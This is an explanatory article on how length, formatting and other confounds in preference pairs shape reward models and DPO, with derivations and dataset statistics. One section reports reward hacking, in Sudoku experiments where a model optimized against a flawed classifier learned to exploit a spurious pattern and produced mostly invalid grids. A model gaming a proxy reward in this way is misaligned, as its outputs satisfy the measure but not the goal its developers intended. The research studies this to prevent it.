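# Confounded differences between chosen and rejected responses in preference data

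## What a preference pair says and what it leaves open

Developers train language models partly on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. A person or another language model decides which response is better. Training on many pairs shifts the model towards the kind of response that was chosen. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write a test of success. Software can check the answer to a sum, but, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), it cannot easily verify the creativity, pace or plot of a story.

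Two responses to the same prompt seldom differ in only one respect. The chosen response may be more accurate than the rejected one but also longer, warmer and more heavily formatted, and the label applies to the whole response. A confounded difference is one that occurs together with the intended difference, so the two can't be separated using the label. A model trained on such data may learn to produce the extra attribute whether or not it helps. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists length bias, a preference for longer responses beyond what their content warrants, among the unexpected difficulties of the method.

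### How people and models label the pairs

The dataset of 40,476 comparisons that Wang and colleagues built at the chip maker NVIDIA is an example of careful human collection. The prompts come mostly from two archives of real chatbot conversations, and two models from a pool of 17 responded to each. Three to five annotators rated every pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The team then dropped any pair for which an annotator had found neither response valid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three annotations that agreed most closely and averaged them, discarding the pair if those three lay more than two points apart.

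Much of this detail never reaches the model. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes how developers often reduce a ranking to a chosen and a rejected response and ignore the size of the gap. Training also leaves out the written justifications, since the standard losses don't use them. When people are forced to choose, a decisive judgement and an undecided person's reluctant one get the same label, according to *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026).

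Other developers use a language model as the annotator. GPT-4 annotated UltraFeedback and Nectar, two datasets from 2023. Wang and colleagues accept that this improved on poorly supervised human labels, but they report that GPT-4 is only 86.0% accurate on RewardBench, a benchmark for judges and reward models. They also point to its known tendency to favour its own responses and those of models trained to respond similarly.

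How much the two responses have in common also depends on where they came from. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, distinguish on-policy pairs, in which the model under training (the policy) wrote both responses, from off-policy pairs, in which other models wrote them. On the same 32,000 prompts, the responses in an on-policy pair shared on average 39% of their combined vocabulary, against 18% for an off-policy pair, although the number of single-character edits needed to turn one response into the other was about the same for both kinds of pair. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the two responses are replies to the same Reddit post and may have little in common beyond the question.

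### From the label to the loss

Most training on preference pairs starts from a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the judge prefers the first, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ is 50%, and if $y_1$ scores 2 higher, it is about 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change this probability.

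A reward model is a model that learns such scores from data. Developers usually make one by adding a small output layer to a language model, so that it returns a single number for a prompt and a response, and then fit it by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over its pairs, $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r_\phi$ the reward model with parameters $\phi$. The difference inside $\sigma$ is the margin. A margin of 0 costs about 0.69 and a margin of 2 about 0.13, so training pushes the margin up. It makes no difference to the loss how the reward model arrives at the margin, whether by checking the facts or by counting the words.

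The reward model then guides the training of the policy. In the usual formulation, reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ produces response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The average now runs over prompts from the data and responses that the policy itself generates. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

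Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. For any score $r$, the policy that maximizes the objective above is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is that best policy and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts what is left into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy on the pairs directly:

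$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The score is now the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues write that a training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the current scores rank wrongly. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues add that both probabilities may rise, or that of the chosen response may fall, as long as the gap between them widens. In each case the step acts on the whole response, because the log-probability is a sum over all its words, and a friendly greeting is added to that sum in the same way as a corrected figure.

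### One label, thirty-one explanations

Consider the prompt "How long should I boil an egg to get a hard yolk?" and two invented responses. The annotator rejects this one:

> Boil it for 4 minutes, then put it in cold water.

and chooses this one:

> Good question, and an easy one to get right!
>
> - Boil the egg for 10 minutes.
> - Put it in cold water straight away, which stops the cooking.
>
> A very large egg may need a minute more.

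The chosen response corrects the boiling time, because four minutes leaves the yolk runny. It is also three times as long, puts its instructions in a bulleted list, opens warmly and ends with a caveat. The annotator may have cared about any one of these five differences or several at once, so $2^5 - 1 = 31$ explanations fit the label, one for each non-empty subset of the differences. Fifteen of them do not include the correction.

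Even 31 is arguably too low, because the annotator might have preferred the response despite finding the greeting irritating. If each difference can count for the response, against it or not at all, and at least one counts in its favour, there are $3^5 - 2^5 = 211$ combinations, ignoring how much each difference mattered.

Suppose that in a second pair, both responses are the short one, except that the first has "10 minutes" where the second has "4 minutes", and the annotator chooses the first. This pair has only one difference, so it has only one explanation. If the annotator applied the same criteria to both pairs, the correction must also have counted in the egg example, which rules out 15 of the 31 explanations and leaves 16. The greeting may also have counted. A third pair that differed only in the greeting would halve the number again to eight, whichever response the annotator chose.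 Length is harder to isolate, because almost any addition to a response makes it longer.

Collecting more pairs like the first does not help if the five differences keep occurring together. Theorists have proved for simple models that the learned score can then give weight to the wrong differences. Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the same idea in 1970 in research on how a program can learn a concept from examples. According to *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*, he introduced the "near miss", a negative example that is very similar to a positive one. Because the two examples differ so little, the learner has few candidates for what the concept requires.

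Near misses are hard to produce in ordinary prose. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues build pairs by revision, and in one of their examples they told GPT-4 Turbo to revise a response about a table of restaurants as little as possible. The model corrected the number of restaurants in Paris from two to three but also added a remark about the city's reputation for food.

Another approach is to record why each response was preferred. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) labels responses to legal questions by a fixed rule. Where the source documents allow an answer, the rule compares two responses on whether they attempt one, then on faithfulness to the documents, correctness and completeness, in that order, and the first difference decides the label. Where the documents do not allow an answer, the response that abstains wins. The rule produced 1,220 pairs from 3,600 comparisons,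 each pair recorded with the dimension that decided it, and ties were not used. The record shows why a response won, but the two responses may still differ in length or wording, and a standard reward-model loss would still receive only the label, without the reason.

### Three situations behind the word "bias"

Knowing which difference led to the label is not enough to decide what to do about the others. People who work with preference data use the terms "length bias" and "format bias" for at least three different situations, and a remedy that works in one can do harm in another.

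The attribute may be irrelevant to quality. In the mathematics prompts of RewardBench, Wang and colleagues found that the chosen solutions put the final answer in a typeset box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model that scores boxed answers higher would do well there without checking any arithmetic. Careless labelling can create such a pattern, and so can the choice of what to label. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, imagine a translation dataset in which every sentence containing "united nations" happens to be a good translation. The aim in these cases is a reward model that ignores the attribute. Developers can correct the labels or add data in which the attribute no longer predicts them, and they lose nothing of value if its influence falls to zero.

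In other cases, annotators want the attribute. Wang and colleagues asked their code annotators to assess whether a program had enough comments to be readable and whether it followed established coding styles, so a preference for commented code in their data is intended. Lambert considers style central to what preference training contributes, and contrasts a blunt and a supportive reply to someone panicking about a presentation. For that person, warmth is a quality feature, meaning an attribute the preference is meant to reward, and a correction that removed it would make the model worse. Developers still have to decide how much warmth to reward and for which prompts.

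The label alone does not show that annotators want anything, either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who gave scores of 100 and 0, on a 100-point scale, to two descriptions of the same tampering with boron controls, phrased in different technical terms. The annotator probably did not want one set of terms over the other. The paper treats gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent texts as a sign that the annotator is reacting to surface wording and making up the criteria on the spot.

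In the third situation, which is the most awkward in practice, the attribute tends to occur with quality. Longer answers often contain more facts, so an annotator who cares only about facts, and never notices length, will still tend to choose the longer response. Length is then a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data although nobody means to reward it. The typeset box is also spurious, but length is harder to correct for, since a flat penalty on it would also lower the scores of responses that are longer because they contain more information. The data need comparisons that separate length from quality, such as a concise response against a padded one with the same facts, or two responses of equal length of which one is better informed.

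Length can fit all three descriptions within a single dataset. It may be padding in one response, a requested level of detail in another, and a by-product of good content in a third. This variation limits what any uniform correction for length can achieve.

Errors of this kind grow when a model is optimized against the learned score, a problem known as reward hacking. Pang and colleagues, who call it reward gaming, demonstrated it on Sudoku grids, whose validity is easy to check. They trained a small classifier on one million labelled grids, including 500 invalid grids labelled "valid". All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier was right on 99.3% of held-out grids but accepted all 1,000 invalid test grids that ended in 7. When they used it as the reward for a model that completes grids, about 85% of the completions ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A model trained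 to imitate the positive examples, errors included, produced 74.7% valid grids. The set-up made failure somewhat more likely, since the models were tiny and the researchers chose $\beta$ to obtain the highest reward, but only 0.05% of the training examples were mislabelled.

Their second experiment did not rely on labelling errors. A valid Sudoku never repeats a number in its last row, but 99.9% of the invalid grids in this dataset did, so a last row without repeats was a real sign of validity, much as length can be a real sign of content. The classifier was right on 99.9% of held-out grids. In the first 1,500 steps of training against it, most of the model's completions had no repeats in the last row and earned a high reward, but 92.8% of those completions were invalid.

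## The mathematics of which difference is learned

Many differences between two responses could explain why an annotator preferred one, but training on thousands of such pairs produces one model, which rewards some differences more than others. We can calculate how much if the model is simple enough. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, did this for DPO with a log-linear policy, where each response has a list of numerical features, such as accuracy and length, and a weight on each feature raises or lowers the response's probability. They conclude that DPO almost always puts some weight on spurious features. Whether it does depends on how the annotators choose, and in one important case the weight is zero.

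### DPO as logistic regression

Let $f(x,y)$ be the list of features of response $y$ to prompt $x$. A log-linear policy has the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(x,y)}}{Z_\theta(x)}$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights and $Z_\theta(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model has the same form with weights $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $w = \theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the change that training has made, then

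$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = w\cdot f(x,y) - \log\frac{Z_\theta(x)}{Z_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$$

As Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning*, the last term cancels within each pair. What remains is the difference between the features of the two responses, $d = f(x,y_c) - f(x,y_r)$, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\, w\cdot d)\big]$$

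This is logistic regression without an intercept, with feature differences as inputs. A feature that has the same value in both responses adds nothing to $w\cdot d$, so that pair provides no information about it. With $\beta = 1$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} = 0$, the formula is also the loss of a linear reward model, so Moya and colleagues extend their results to reward models.

They divide the features into quality features (subscript $q$), which determine how good a response is, and spurious features (subscript $s$), which do not. They also assume that changing a spurious feature without changing the quality features would not affect the annotators' preferences.

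### The first step and the equilibrium

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(w) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(1-\sigma(\beta\, w\cdot d)\big)\, d\big]$$

Each pair pushes the weights in the direction of its own feature difference, most strongly when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Before training, $w = 0$ and the factor in front of $d$ is one half for every pair, so the gradient is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu$, where $\mu = \mathbb{E}[d]$ is the mean difference between chosen and rejected responses. The first step therefore moves each weight in proportion to its feature's mean difference. If chosen responses are longer on average, the weight on length rises in that step, whether or not length influenced any annotator.

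This does not settle where the weight ends up, because later steps could reverse the rise. While margins are small, $1-\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac z4$. According to Moya and colleagues, the error of this approximation is below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. With it, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(w) \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\, w, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[d\,d^{\top}\big]$$

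The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the second moments of the differences. Its diagonal entries are the average squared difference in each feature, and its other entries are average products, which are large when two features tend to differ together. Training comes to rest where the gradient is zero:

$$\Sigma\, w = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

For one quality feature and one spurious feature, the solution for the spurious weight is

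$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{qq}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{qs}\,\mu_q}{\Sigma_{qq}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{qs}^2}$$

### Mean bias and leakage

Moya and colleagues identify two routes to spurious weight, one for each term in the numerator of the general form of this solution. The first, which they call mean bias, arises because chosen responses have more of the spurious feature on average, so $\mu_s$ is not zero. If length and quality were unrelated ($\Sigma_{qs}=0$), this would be the only route, and the weight on length would settle at $2\mu_s/(\beta\Sigma_{ss})$.

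The other route is leakage, which arises when the spurious feature is correlated with quality, even if chosen and rejected responses have the same average length. The minus sign in the formula means that a positive correlation lowers the weight on length, rather than giving length some of the credit for quality as the name suggests. If better responses tend to be longer but chosen responses are no longer than rejected ones on average, then the chosen responses are shorter than their quality would predict, and the regression gives length a negative weight. With $\beta=1$, second moments of 1, a correlation of 0.8 and mean differences of 0.5 in quality and 0 in length, the weights are 2.78 for quality and −2.22 for length.

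Their theorem concerns the two routes together. It requires that no feature difference be an exact combination of the others, so that $\Sigma$ has an inverse. If $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{qs}$ is then different from zero, the spurious weight is "generically" different from zero too. The word has a technical meaning here: the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so anyone who picked $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ at random would have no chance of hitting one. In the two-feature case the exception is

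$$\mu_s = \frac{\Sigma_{qs}}{\Sigma_{qq}}\,\mu_q$$

which means that chosen responses are longer by exactly the amount that their better quality predicts.

### When the two routes cancel

However, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are not picked at random. The mean difference results from the annotators' choices, and a very common model of those choices always leads to the exception, exact cancellation. Moya and colleagues mention this special case only to set it aside, and the following calculation is not theirs.

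Take two responses in arbitrary order and let $\delta$ be the features of the first minus those of the second. Suppose that annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model with weights $a$, so they choose the first response with probability $\sigma(a\cdot\delta)$. The difference between chosen and rejected is then $\delta$ with that probability and $-\delta$ otherwise. Its average for this pair is

$$\big(2\sigma(a\cdot\delta) - 1\big)\,\delta \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,(a\cdot\delta)\,\delta$$

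where the approximation again assumes small margins. The product $d\,d^{\top}$ is the same whichever response wins, so averaging over all pairs gives

$$\mu \approx \tfrac12\,\Sigma\, a$$

Substituting this into the equilibrium condition $\Sigma w = \tfrac{2}{\beta}\mu$ gives $\Sigma w = \tfrac1\beta\Sigma a$, so $w = a/\beta$. DPO recovers the annotators' weights, divided by $\beta$. The paper's assumption about preferences implies that those weights are zero for every spurious feature. If so, mean bias and leakage cancel exactly and DPO gives those features zero weight, however strongly length and quality are correlated.

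The result does not depend on small margins, which only simplify the algebra. If we set $\beta w = a$ in the exact gradient, the contributions of "first response wins" and "second response wins" cancel for every $\delta$, so the full logistic loss has the same minimum. The Bradley–Terry form is also unnecessary if the feature differences follow a joint normal distribution. The average length difference at a given quality difference is then proportional to that quality difference, so any noisy rule that depends only on quality leads to zero weight on length.

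This is because, as in regression generally, a model that has both quality and length available effectively compares responses of equal quality, among which the longer one wins no more often than the shorter. Moya and colleagues note that their theory does not require annotators to follow a Bradley–Terry model. The equilibrium formula does hold for any $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, but the annotators' behaviour determines whether a dataset falls under the rule or the exception.

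### An example with two features

Let $\beta = 1$, let the differences in quality and length both have variance 1 before labelling, and let their correlation be 0.8. The annotators care about quality with weight 1 and ignore length, so $a = (1, 0)$. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac12\,\Sigma\, a = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5\\ 0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

The first step moves the two weights in the ratio 0.5 to 0.4, so after one step the model weights length almost as heavily as quality. The margins in this example are not tiny, but if the differences are normally distributed, the exact means are about 0.41 and 0.33, which are in the same ratio. At equilibrium, leakage contributes −2.22 to the weight on length, which cancels the +2.22 from mean bias.

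The path between these two points depends on how often the data separate length from quality. The weights on quality and length rise together along the shared direction, while one rises and the other falls along the separating direction. The second moments of the data along these directions are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, 1.8 and 0.2. Along each direction, the gap between the current and final weights closes at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue, so the model learns the shared direction nine times faster. Early in training, it therefore puts weight on both quality and length, and it removes the unneeded weight on length only much later.

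In the linear approximation the weights are

$$w_q(t) = 1 - \tfrac12\big(e^{-0.45t}+e^{-0.05t}\big), \qquad w_s(t) = \tfrac12\big(e^{-0.05t}-e^{-0.45t}\big)$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps.

| Training time $t$ | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Share of the possible fall in loss achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 54% |
| 5.5 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 94% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 99% |
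| 60 | 0.98 | 0.02 | over 99.9% |

The weight on length peaks at about $t = 5.5$, when the loss has already fallen by 94% of the amount it can fall. A developer who saw the loss curve flatten might reasonably stop there. The last 6% of the improvement comes mostly from pairs in which the gap in length does not match the gap in quality, and these pairs remove the weight on length. In some of them the longer response is worse, and in others it is better by much more or much less than its length suggests.

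### What restores the weight

Besides early stopping, a real dataset or training run can depart from the cancellation case in several ways. The most direct is that annotators do reward length. If they give quality and length equal weight and both mean differences are 0.5, both weights settle at $0.5\times 2/1.8 \approx 0.56$. Longer training doesn't change this, because there is nothing to learn in the separating direction. In a log-linear policy, a weight of 0.56 multiplies the odds of a response that is one unit longer by $e^{0.56} \approx 1.7$ compared with the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights would be ten times as large and the factor would be about 260.

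The average length difference is 0.5 in this dataset and 0.4 in the one whose annotators ignored length. Chosen responses are clearly longer in both, but the final weight on length is 0.56 in the first and 0 in the second. To distinguish the two cases, one has to know both the average length difference and how much of it the difference in quality explains.

Even that comparison requires an independent measure of quality. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) studies debiasing without a list of the spurious features. In its model, several annotators each base their scores on some of the hidden factors behind a response. If one uses factors 1 to 4 and another uses factors 3 to 5, they share factors 3 and 4. Under conditions that include linear scoring and enough variety among annotators, the data determine the shared factors.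 These are the quality factors only if every annotator uses all of the quality factors and no spurious factor is common to all annotators. If all annotators favor longer responses, for example, the data can't distinguish length from quality.

Ng and colleagues also treat the case in which a developer can name the suspect attribute, such as length. Their method then looks for factors that are statistically independent of that attribute, which does not require varied annotators. However, they class any factor that depends on length as spurious, so when length accompanies quality, their definition would also exclude useful detail that makes responses longer.

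A subtler departure occurs when annotators ignore length but the model has an incomplete measure of quality. Suppose that the quality feature in the example equals true quality plus independent noise of variance 0.25. The annotators still judge true quality alone. Now

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix} w = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

and the weights settle at 0.59 for measured quality and 0.33 for length. Length helps to predict the label because it contains information about quality that the noisy feature lacks. The same would happen if annotators checked a fact that the model could not check, and responses that got the fact right tended to be longer. Of all the departures, this is probably the hardest to avoid with language models. It requires no mistake by the annotators, and the model that uses length really does predict their choices better than one that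 does not.

The data may also never separate the features. Moya and colleagues built such a case when they extended their analysis to reward models. They used five items, but only three pairs had a strict preference. In one pair, the items differed by the same amount in the spurious feature and one quality feature. In the other two, the spurious feature did not differ. Annotators gave the quality feature a weight of 0.1 and the spurious one a weight of 0, but the labels can determine only the sum of the two weights. Gradient descent from zero would split that sum equally, giving each feature 0.05. This is the egg example with the correction and the greeting always appearing together. The matrix $\Sigma$ has no inverse here, so the theorem does not apply, and more comparisons of the same three pairs would not determine the two weights separately.

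Regularization, which penalizes large weights, also restores some of the spurious weight. In the example with annotator weights of (1, 0), adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ with $\lambda = 0.05$ shrinks the shared component by 10% and the separating component by 50%, which leaves a weight of 0.70 on quality and 0.20 on length. This happens because the penalty is smaller when the weight is spread over two correlated features than when it is concentrated on one. DPO's parameter $\beta$ does not have this effect, since it divides all the final weights by the same number. But it does affect the speed of training, and so the outcome of a run that stops early.

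These distinctions matter for interpreting the paper's simulations. As described, the linear dataset has spurious features drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, and its labels depend on "the full feature difference", including the spurious part. The simulated annotators therefore reward the spurious features, although the theory assumes they do not. In another simulation, Moya and colleagues drew the feature differences directly from a normal distribution with a mean they chose, without simulating an annotator. Both simulations should produce nonzero spurious weights, and neither tests the case where annotators judge only quality.

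Moya and colleagues did test it in one run, with correlated features and labels that follow a Bradley–Terry model of the quality features. The spurious weights first rose too high and then slowly fell, much as in the table above. After 15,000 steps the weights were still higher than the formula predicts, which they attribute to margins that had grown too large for the linear approximation. Slow learning in the separating direction could have the same effect. With their learning rate of 0.005 and $\beta$ of 0.5, that many steps would close 99% of the gap along a direction with a second moment of 1, but only about 69% along one with a second moment of 0.25.

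### Why more data of the same kind may not help

A spurious weight does no harm to the ranking of responses as long as the spurious feature keeps predicting the label. Moya and colleagues therefore consider what happens when a model trained on pairs from one distribution, $P$, meets pairs from another, $Q$. They use the expected margin, the average gap between the scores of preferred and dispreferred responses:

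$$m_D = \beta\, w_q\cdot\mu_q^{(D)} + \beta\, w_s\cdot\mu_s^{(D)}$$

where $D$ stands for either distribution. If the quality differences have the same mean in both, only the second term changes. For small margins, the average log-likelihood of the preferences changes by about

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\, w_s\cdot\big(\mu_s^{(Q)} - \mu_s^{(P)}\big)$$

so a loss requires both a spurious weight and a shift in the spurious feature.

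In the example with both weights at 0.56, the expected margin on training data is 0.56, half of it from length. If preferred and dispreferred responses have the same average length when the model is used, the expected margin falls to 0.28. Length still varies from pair to pair, so it adds noise and reverses the ranking of some pairs. Moya and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned from verbose correct programs and then underrates concise correct ones. If preferred responses are instead shorter by as much as they were longer in training, the two terms cancel and the average margin is zero.

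To show what additional data can do, they split the shortfall on $Q$ into two parts. With $J_Q(w)$ for the average log-likelihood on $Q$, $w_Q$ for the best weights for $Q$, $w_P$ for the weights that unlimited training data from $P$ would produce, and $\hat w$ for the weights learned from $n$ pairs,

$$J_Q(w_Q) - J_Q(\hat w) = \underbrace{J_Q(w_Q) - J_Q(w_P)}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{J_Q(w_P) - J_Q(\hat w)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

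The estimation part shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, apart from a small remainder due to regularization. The shift part does not depend on $n$. More pairs from $P$ bring $\hat w$ closer to $w_P$, even if $w_P$ rewards length. The split itself is simple arithmetic, but the proof needs further conditions, including bounded features and weights and a limit on how much the geometry of the data differs between $P$ and $Q$.

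The lay summary of *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* draws a broader conclusion, that more training data does not fix the problem unless the structure of the supervision changes. That holds when annotators reward the spurious feature, when the feature stands in for quality the model cannot measure, or when the data never separate the feature from quality. In the cancellation case, however, $w_P$ has no spurious part, and any weight on length in a fully trained model is a sampling error. For the two-feature example, still assuming small margins, the standard formula for logistic regression gives this error a typical size of about $3.3/\sqrt n$, or 0.33 with 100 pairs and 0.03 with 10,000. More data of the same kind therefore shrinks the weight toward zero. It can also reduce the effect of early stopping, since a developer who goes through the data only once takes more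 training steps when there are more pairs.

One of the paper's simulations appears to contradict this. Moya and colleagues generated labels from quality features alone, with a correlation of 0.75 between the quality and spurious features, and trained on up to 50,000 pairs. When the spurious features changed sign in the test data, accuracy stayed slightly below chance however many pairs they used. But they had limited the overall size of the weights to 1 and added a slight penalty, and such a limit can keep weight on the spurious features. If all features had the same variance and each spurious feature was paired with one quality feature, accuracy would stay above chance even under the tightest limit, so the limit could not fully explain the result. The spurious features may have had a larger variance, which would make them more influential. The appendix refers readers to the released code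 for the remaining settings.

### What "easiest to learn" means

Length bias is often explained by saying that models learn the easiest feature first. For a log-linear model, the two-feature example lets us define the easiest direction precisely, as the one along which the training pairs differ most. That direction depends on how the model represents the features as well as on the data. If length were measured in units half as large, the length differences would double numerically, and the first step would change the weights on quality and length in the ratio 0.5 to 0.8. Each old unit of length would now count as two, so its effect on the score would be more than three times that of a unit of quality, even though annotators still ignored length. At equilibrium, the weight on length would still be zero.

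Research on neural networks defines simplicity in other ways. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, call a feature simple if a boundary made of few straight pieces can separate the classes with it. Simplicity bias is networks' tendency to rely on simple features and ignore more complex ones that predict the label equally well or better. By this definition, length is about as simple as a feature can be, because one threshold on the difference in word count yields a prediction. Checking whether a proof is valid requires a far more complicated function of the text. Simplicity bias depends on the shape of the function the network has to compute, whereas the speed of learning in the log-linear example depends on the size of the differences.

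Gradient starvation is a separate mechanism, which Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) analysed in *Gradient Starvation* using a linear approximation of how networks train. In this approximation, a feature is easy to learn if it has a large singular value, which roughly means that it is strong and occurs in many examples. Once the network classifies those examples confidently using the easy feature, they produce too little gradient for it to learn their other features well. The factor $1-\sigma(\beta w\cdot d)$ in the DPO gradient shrinks in the same way, from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.05 at a margin of 3. If length alone brings a pair to a margin of 3, a factual correction in the same pair has about a tenth of its original influence on the weights.

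The linear approximation used for the table above replaces this factor with a straight line, so it captures the slow learning of the separating direction but only part of starvation. The two effects would normally add up. In a log-linear model with noisy labels, both effects only delay learning, because the loss has a single minimum that gradient descent eventually reaches. Pairs in which the easy feature points the wrong way keep their large gradients and correct the weights over time. The correction can be slow if such pairs are as rare as the exceptions in Pang and colleagues' second Sudoku experiment.

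### From log-linear models to large networks

The log-linear results identify properties of the data that lead to spurious weight, but they do not predict how much weight a large network will place on a given attribute. The formulas assume a fixed list of features, already divided into quality and spurious ones. A network forms its features during training, and a single internal feature may respond to both detail and length, in which case it is unclear what zero spurious weight would mean.

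A large network may not have a single equilibrium either. It may be able to rank every training pair as labeled, including pairs with accidental or mistaken labels. The logistic loss then has no minimum at any finite margin, because larger margins always reduce it, and many functions fit the training pairs equally well. Which of these functions the network approaches depends on its architecture, initial weights and optimizer. Confounding could be more harmful than in the log-linear case if the network memorizes the few pairs that separate length from quality and relies on length for everything else. It could also be less harmful, because a pretrained network may already represent accuracy well enough to use it from the start.

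The deployment results are also limited to how well a model's scores order pairs of existing responses, whereas a language model in use generates its own. A small error in the scores may matter little for ranking but a great deal once optimization pushes the policy toward responses that exploit it. Moya and colleagues found the same qualitative pattern in a small neural network and in a language model with one billion parameters, both trained on synthetic preferences. They leave larger models and natural preference data to future work.

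## Measurements of collected preferences and public votes

Anyone with a preference dataset can compute the average difference in length or formatting between chosen and rejected responses. In a log-linear model, this difference sets the direction of the first training step. Finding out how much of a difference in length accompanies better content is harder. Researchers have tried to separate length from content using choices that people or models had already made, without editing any responses.

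### Average differences

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2024) compares the chosen and rejected responses in four collections. One consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two responses from unnamed models. Another comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares its own responses to 805 prompts with another model's.

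| Collection | Who chose | Pairs | Words in chosen responses | Words in rejected responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 49,865 | 192 | 160 | 20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 169,927 | 325 | 239 | 36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61,135 | 198 | 175 | 13% |
| RLHFlow (a mixture of public datasets) | Mixed | 700,000 | 167 | 140 | 19% |

Both people and GPT-4 also tended to choose responses with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. In the Arena votes, 18.5% of preferred responses contained the exclamation pattern, compared with 15.8% of the others. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but the human voters did not.

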